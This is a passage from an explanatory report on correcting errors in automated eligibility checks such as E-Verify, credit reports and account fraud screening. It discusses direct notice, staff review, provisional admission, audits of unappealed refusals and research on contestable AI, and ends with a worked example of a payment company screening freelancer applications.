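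| US due process | Yes, from public bodies | Enough to respond to | Usually, sometimes after the loss | None fixed | Depends on the program |
| Credit reports and background checks | Yes | Copy of the file | Investigation, often by exchange of codes | 30 days for the reporting company | Company must verify the entry or delete it |
| E-Verify | Mostly through the employer | Type of mismatch | In some cases before a mismatch, otherwise if the worker contests | Eight working days for the worker | Worker must prove the right to work |
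| Colorado from 2027 | Yes | Yes | On request | 30 days for the explanation | Person must ask for a correction |
| Discrimination suit | No | Only through the court | By a judge | 180 or 300 days to file a federal complaint | Applicants must show a disparity, then the company must justify it |

### Do people use these rights?

Nobody seems to count how many people ask for an explanation or a human decision under the GDPR. The best evidence is on US credit reports, and it is old. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, staff helped 1,001 people review their reports line by line. About a quarter found a potentially important error, and 21 percent of all participants got at least one report changed after a dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted about 8 million disputes in 2011, when the three big credit bureaus had files on more than 200 million people. That is about 4 disputes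 per 100 people.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an error can stay in a file for years and the second figure covers one year. But the gap is large, which suggests that many people have errors they could get fixed and don't, even though the law provides free disputes, a deadline and a burden of proof in their favor. The bureau also found that only about one person in five looked at their report in a given year.

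BEUC argues for individual rights on the grounds that without an explanation, people can't detect a mistake or discrimination, and so can't use their other rights. It adds that companies are less likely to use criteria they couldn't defend if they may have to explain their decisions. One person's claim can also help others, as with the SCHUFA ruling, which came from a single refused loan and applies to credit scoring across the EU.

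In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the technology law scholars Edwards and Veale argued against relying on such rights. They wrote that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. The benefits research described earlier supports this claim. Relying on rights also creates the most work for the people who are refused most often. An applicant rejected by ten employers using the same hiring software would have to send ten requests and compare ten explanations to find a problem that the software company could have found with one test.

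Both arguments seem right about different things, and much depends on whether a successful challenge helps anyone besides the person who brought it. Terry Carney's rulings against Robodebt applied only to the people who had appealed, and a credit dispute usually fixes only one file. Under rules like these, errors persist for everyone who doesn't complain, and those people are probably worse off on average than those who do. BEUC partly accepts this, because it also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked.

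## Which design choices let errors be found and corrected?

An operator can build a gatekeeper that catches some of its own mistakes, including ones that nobody complains about. The most detailed plan for doing this in a working system is still the list of recommendations in Westat's 2012 report on E-Verify. USCIS replied to some of them in its summary of the report:

| Westat's recommendation | USCIS's reply |
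|---|---|
| Tell workers about mismatches directly | Adopted, by email, for workers who give an address |
| Ask people who say they are citizens for a passport or old A-number before issuing a mismatch | In effect declined, since workers may already show a passport, or phone after the mismatch |
| Clear visitors provisionally when their arrival record is missing, and recheck later | Added a faster database of arrivals instead |
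| Clear some temporary visa holders on condition that the employer confirms the job is allowed | Under analysis |
| Redesign the forms that feed the databases | Begun, with more space for long surnames on Form I-9 |
| Don't repeat a mismatch that the worker has already resolved | None |
| Recheck every unresolved case before the final answer | None |
| Stop charging noncitizens to correct DHS records | None |

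USCIS said it was developing a way to review final nonconfirmations issued to authorized workers, but E-Verify still had no formal appeal process in 2025.

### Telling the person directly

Notifying workers directly of a mismatch should help a lot, because Westat attributed most wrong final answers to employers who didn't explain the mismatch properly. But the employer must enter the worker's email address into E-Verify before USCIS can email the worker, according to E-Verify's *Employee Email Notifications*.

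Many employers don't enter the addresses their workers give them. In 2015 Westat surveyed 2,851 employers, and 83 percent said their workers at least sometimes gave an address. Of those employers, 47 percent never entered it and only 35 percent always did (*Findings of the E-Verify Employer Survey*, 2016).

If the emails had existed in fiscal year 2009, they might have reached 35 percent of the roughly 10,100 authorized workers whose employers hadn't properly informed them. If 92 percent of the workers reached had then cleared the mismatch, there would have been about 3,300 fewer wrong final answers, out of 11,900. The real effect is probably smaller, because an employer who doesn't pass on notices is unlikely to be careful about entering email addresses.

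E-Verify's sample reminder email tells a worker who hasn't received a Further Action Notice to get a copy from the employer, so someone whose manager withheld the notice must ask that manager for it. Attaching the notice to the email or putting it behind a secure login would avoid this.

In E-Verify+, a newer version of the service, workers enter their own details online. The system tells them about a mismatch and how to correct it, while the employer sees only that the result is pending, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About E-Verify*. An employer who doesn't know about a mismatch can't punish a worker for it, though a long wait may give it away. Employers often do punish workers. In the 2015 survey, 30 percent of employers whose workers had received mismatches admitted restricting the assignments of those who contested them.

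Direct notice costs little by email and more by post. It fails when the address is wrong or the message looks like a scam. Westat also worried that employers might stop giving notice themselves if they thought the government was doing it, so an operator that adds direct notice should check whether the original notices still go out.

### Looking again before refusing

A second look by staff is the best-supported measure on the list. It cost USCIS about $7 a case in 2008 and prevented most of the wrong final answers in cases that reached the agency. Extending it to Social Security mismatches would have been affordable, at about $620,000 for the 88,235 cases that SSA processed in fiscal year 2009, assuming the same $7 a case. The benefit is less certain, because a reviewer needs evidence that the software lacked, and most of the name changes in question were missing from the government's files.

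Some errors call for a better matching rule rather than more review. Even after staff review, just 67 percent of final nonconfirmations were correct when the date of birth was the only mismatch with DHS's records. One reason is that some countries use the date a birth was registered as the official birth date, so the dates on a worker's documents can differ by days or weeks. Westat suggested that E-Verify accept differences of less than 31 days. That would also clear some unauthorized workers, since 70 percent of the final nonconfirmations in these cases were correct.

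The operator can also search for proof that it or another authority already holds before asking the person for anything. Texas checked flagged voters against driver's license records only after the counties had mailed notices. Westat found a similar opportunity in E-Verify. When someone claims to be a citizen and Social Security can't confirm it, the system searches DHS's naturalization records but not its records of permanent residents. Permanent residents may also work, so an old green card record would be enough to clear the worker. The system refuses people because it can't confirm their citizenship, even though the law only requires it to confirm their right to work.

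Accepting the old record has a small downside. Some people lose permanent residence and could still pass the check on an old record. A permanent resident who falsely claimed to be a citizen would also pass, though that person could have worked legally anyway.

Westat's proposal to ask for a passport or A-number before issuing a mismatch would add only one question for a small group of workers. USCIS's answer that these workers can phone afterward isn't very convincing, because by then they face a deadline and their employer may not have passed on the notice.

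Searching more databases also reduces privacy. People may reasonably object when an agency reuses records they gave another agency for a different purpose, as SAVE's critics did. Old records in the newly linked databases can also produce new false flags, so an operator should use the extra data mainly to clear people.

### Admitting people while the records catch up

Provisional admission makes sense when the operator expects the missing record to arrive soon. Westat recommended it for cases where E-Verify couldn't find a visitor's I-94 number. The system would clear the worker for now, search again after allowing time for the paperwork to arrive, and issue a mismatch only if the record was still missing. The wait would shorten as DHS got faster, and the arrangement would end once new records appeared promptly.

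The evidence for this is unusually clear because almost none of these workers were unauthorized. The same rule would be much worse for a mismatch that mostly catches unauthorized people, since each would gain a few weeks of work. USCIS's faster arrivals database addresses the cause but doesn't help people whose records are late for other reasons.

The automatic recheck of contested Social Security cases works on the same principle. Westat wanted it to cover DHS mismatches too, because a record could have arrived since the first search. A recheck can't help if nobody has corrected the record.

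### Making a correction last

Correcting an error in one file often leaves it in another. Westat recommended that SSA send name changes to USCIS automatically, that USCIS send SSA new immigration and citizenship statuses, and that the passport office tell USCIS when someone who became a citizen as a child gets a first passport. Each change would remove a common cause of wrong mismatches without any action by the worker.

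Old software was one obstacle to correcting records. By 2012, DHS had been modernizing its immigration systems for at least ten years, but Westat found that little of this work had helped E-Verify. Fees for name changes were another obstacle, and Westat noted that ending them would mean raising other fees or asking Congress for money. In 2010, GAO had recommended that DHS develop procedures to help workers correct inaccurate records, and DHS officials acknowledged that the process could be better.

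Westat proposed that E-Verify store resolved name mismatches, so that workers could pass later checks even if their records stayed wrong. This would take less work than correcting the records. Someone who cleared a mismatch with false papers would also pass every later check, so Westat suggested that the protection might expire after a set period. E-Verify+ may have a similar effect, because it lets workers carry a verified status to their next employer.

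### Checking your own record in advance

Someone who finds an old surname in their records through Self Check can fix it before starting a job, without a deadline or a worried manager. But very few people seem to know about it. In a 2013 survey of employers published by E-Verify, two years after Self Check launched, 16 percent had heard of it, and 77 percent of those hadn't told anyone about it.

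Use of Self Check is still low. USCIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Extension, Without Change, of a Currently Approved Collection* (2026) estimates that it has 335,000 users a year, fewer than one for every 100 workers whom employers check. If these users are typical of all workers, about 570 of them would otherwise have got a mismatch and cleared it, compared with about 72,000 people who did so in fiscal year 2024. People who suspect a problem are probably more likely to use the service, so the number may be higher. Westat recommended an evaluation of Self Check in 2012, but none seems to have been published.

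The service is also hardest to use for some of the people who need it most. Since August 2025 it has required an account, and new users must pass an identity quiz based on their US credit history, according to E-Verify. A student who arrived last month has no such history, and temporary visa holders had the highest rate of wrong mismatches in Westat's study. But without the quiz, a thief could test stolen identities until one worked.

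Self Check can't fix every error it finds. USCIS acknowledged in a privacy assessment that in rare cases a worker may still get a mismatch because the record can't be changed. Employers may also use the voluntary check as another way to screen workers. E-Verify tells workers to notify the Justice Department if an employer asks them to run a Self Check.

### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

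US unemployment insurance has for years audited denied claims as well as paid ones. States must draw weekly random samples of both, and investigators independent of the original decision review them, according to the Department of Labor. The aim is to find problems across the whole system so that states can prevent future errors, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. The audits give separate error rates for different kinds of denial. The Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) cites the audits in support of clearer forms, since confusing questions can lead to improper denials as well as overpayments.

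An audit finds errors only in the decisions it samples. Most of Michigan's false fraud findings were against people who had already received benefits, so sampling denied claims was probably a poor way to detect them.

E-Verify has no comparable audit, though one would be inexpensive. USCIS could check 1,000 of the roughly 657,000 workers it didn't confirm in fiscal year 2024. If 6 percent turned out to be authorized, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. Even at $500 a person, to cover tracing people who had left their jobs, the audit would cost $500,000. Its results would replace Westat's old assumption about how many authorized workers clear a mismatch, which almost every estimate of wrong final answers depends on.

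Auditors would have difficulty determining the status of workers who didn't reply. They could reduce this problem by searching every available record before trying to contact workers, then publishing a range calculated by assuming that the remaining unknown cases were either all authorized or all unauthorized.

Operators should also publish error rates by cause and by group. Westat's breakdown by cause revealed the I-94 problem, which an average for all mismatches would have hidden. This takes little extra work where the system already stores a reason for each refusal, as E-Verify does.

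An error rate that counts only corrected errors looks better when fewer people hear about their refusals, so an operator should report how many people it reached alongside how many won their challenges. Calculating error rates by group also requires data on nationality, age or race, which the operator should keep away from the model and the people who decide cases. The Dutch tax administration's use of nationality is a good reason for that separation.

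### What research on contestable systems adds

Legal and design researchers have argued that automated systems should be designed from the start to let people contest decisions. Marco Almada's *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) treats the GDPR's right to human intervention as a design requirement, because a meaningful way to contest decisions is hard to add once a system is finished. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combines earlier work into a framework of system features and development practices. The features include safeguards against harmful behavior, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system.

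*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares existing ways of disputing private companies' decisions, including credit card billing disputes and copyright takedowns. It distinguishes laws that set out a detailed procedure from laws that state only a general standard, and considers whether the law gives people any substantive right beyond the chance to object. E-Verify has a well-defined procedure, with forms and deadlines, but offers weak substantive rights, because an authorized worker who loses a job over a wrong final answer has no right to get the job back.

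*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability more narrowly than Alfrink and colleagues do, as giving people information they can use to demand that an operator revoke a decision. Unlike their definition, it leaves out questions such as whether an organization was justified in using the model at all. The narrower definition is easier to test, but a worker who has the right information may still have nobody to send it to.

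*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse," which is learning what to change to get a better result next time. A rejected borrower might want recourse if they accept the decision, but would want to contest it if they think the lender made a mistake. The paper argues that common explanation methods reveal little about whether a decision was wrong, even when people add their own knowledge. An explanation such as "you needed €200 more income" is therefore more useful for recourse than for contesting the rejection.

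*Regulating for AI Legitimacy (2026)* focuses more on institutions. It proposes that companies have an appeals unit separate from the staff who made the decision, and that people who are still dissatisfied can go to an outside body. Reviewers would have guaranteed access to the record, and the company couldn't choose which cases they heard.

User studies have found mixed evidence on whether an appeal makes people feel better treated. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan scenario and found that being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against social media moderation in an online experiment. None of the appeals improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trust or control compared with having no appeal. Many participants used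 their appeals to object to automation itself or to the platform's inconsistency.

The settings differ, and people may simply trust a lender's appeal more than a platform's. But both studies measured perceptions, and a procedure can feel fair without correcting any errors. An operator that tests a new appeals page should therefore also measure how many eligible people get their refusals reversed.

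### Objections to making refusals easier to contest

Appeals may invite fraud. Westat noted that some workers with several final nonconfirmations might be moving from job to job and working through each contest period, which is a drawback of letting people work while they contest. This abuse doesn't seem to happen on a large scale through formal contests, since about ten workers won for each one who contested and lost in fiscal year 2024. Online services face a harder problem, because a spammer can file thousands of appeals. They can limit the number of appeals per identity or device, or ask for something that is easy for one person but hard to fake in bulk, such as a short video call. Most other measures, such as second looks and audits, don't give fraudsters anything to file.

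Telling people why they were rejected may also reveal the matching rules. E-Verify's exact rules are confidential, though Westat's public report describes several of them, such as the tolerance for dates with the day and month swapped. Knowing about this tolerance hardly helps an identity thief, whose stolen details already match exactly. A notice can also name the record that failed to match without giving the threshold for a match.

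The objection is stronger for learned models. If a payment company tells a fraud ring that it noticed 20 applications from one phone, the ring will buy more phones. The company could give the applicant the general reason and the personal data involved, and show the full details only to an independent reviewer. This is a compromise, because the applicant can't contest details they can't see.

Delay is a serious objection when an automated check has to stop something immediately, such as the use of a stolen card. The objection is weaker when the operator can limit access instead of refusing it. Contests can also be slow. The Cato Institute's *Facts About E-Verify* reports that 58,362 workers proved their right to work in 2018, and that nearly 36 percent of those challenges took more than eight days. Earlier evaluations found that most successful contests took well under ten working days. Measures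 taken before a refusal add much less time, and most staff reviews in E-Verify take no more than a day.

The strongest objection to an appeals process is that it can excuse a bad eligibility check. If an operator believes that it will correct nearly all its errors, the earlier cost rule lets it refuse people on weaker evidence. Centrelink could have cited tribunal appeals in its defence throughout Robodebt. An operator can guard against this by using only a correction rate measured by random audits and by investigating every reversal as a defect. It should also decide in advance what error rate would make it turn a rule off. Otherwise it can keep paying for corrections, or leave that expense to the people it refused, without fixing the cause of the errors.

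### An example: screening new accounts

Suppose a payment company for freelancers receives 100,000 applications a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent ones and 1 percent of the genuine ones. Lina, a translator, is one of the 990 genuine applicants it flags. She has just moved into an apartment where the previous tenant ran scams over the same internet connection.

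The model puts Lina's application on hold instead of refusing it, and stores the data it used, its version and the main reasons for the flag. Software then searches for evidence the model didn't have, in sources such as the business register and the company's records of past customers. It finds nothing because she registered her business only last week.

Next, an employee reviews the application without seeing the model's score, and records an opinion before learning why the model flagged it. The employee can't rule out a link to the previous accounts, so Lina gets a limited account that can receive up to $500 but can't send money. The company tells her this by email and text message the same day. The message says that her connection matches one used by closed accounts, lists the personal data involved and explains how to respond. Her time to respond starts when she opens the message. If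 she doesn't open it, the company tries another channel.

After two weeks the software searches the business register again. The search would have cleared Lina, but the register lists her under her maiden name. She uploads her marriage certificate and her new lease. A different employee, who has the authority to overrule the first, opens her account fully within three working days.

The company then corrects her file and notifies the outside fraud service that received the flag. The company also records that she isn't connected to the closed accounts, so the same signal can't block her again without new evidence.

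This table follows everyone the model flagged. It assumes that the search clears 50 percent of the remaining genuine applicants, the employee review 60 percent and the recheck 50 percent, and that each of these steps clears 5 percent of the remaining fraudulent applicants. It also assumes that contests clear 60 percent of the remaining genuine applicants and 2 percent of the remaining fraudulent ones.

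| After this step | Genuine applicants not cleared | Fraudulent applicants not cleared | Share who are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's flag | 990 | 800 | 55% |
| Search of existing records | 495 | 760 | 39% |
| Employee review | 198 | 722 | 22% |
| Recheck after two weeks | 99 | 686 | 13% |
| Contest | 40 | 672 | 6% |

With contests alone, 396 genuine applicants would have remained wrongly refused instead of 40, assuming a 60 percent success rate. Few appeals processes come near that rate once people who never appeal are counted. The full process clears 950 genuine applicants and lets in 128 more fraudulent ones, in addition to the 200 the model missed. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, the process is worthwhile if wrongly refusing a customer is at least about one-seventh as bad as admitting a fraudster.

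Each month, the company also audits 100 randomly chosen refusals that nobody contested, and would expect to find about six mistakes. One month's sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely, but after a year the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The company publishes the results by the reason for the flag. If most of the people refused over a shared internet connection turn out to be genuine, it stops using that signal to hold applications, so the next tenant in Lina's building can get an account without having to prove anything.
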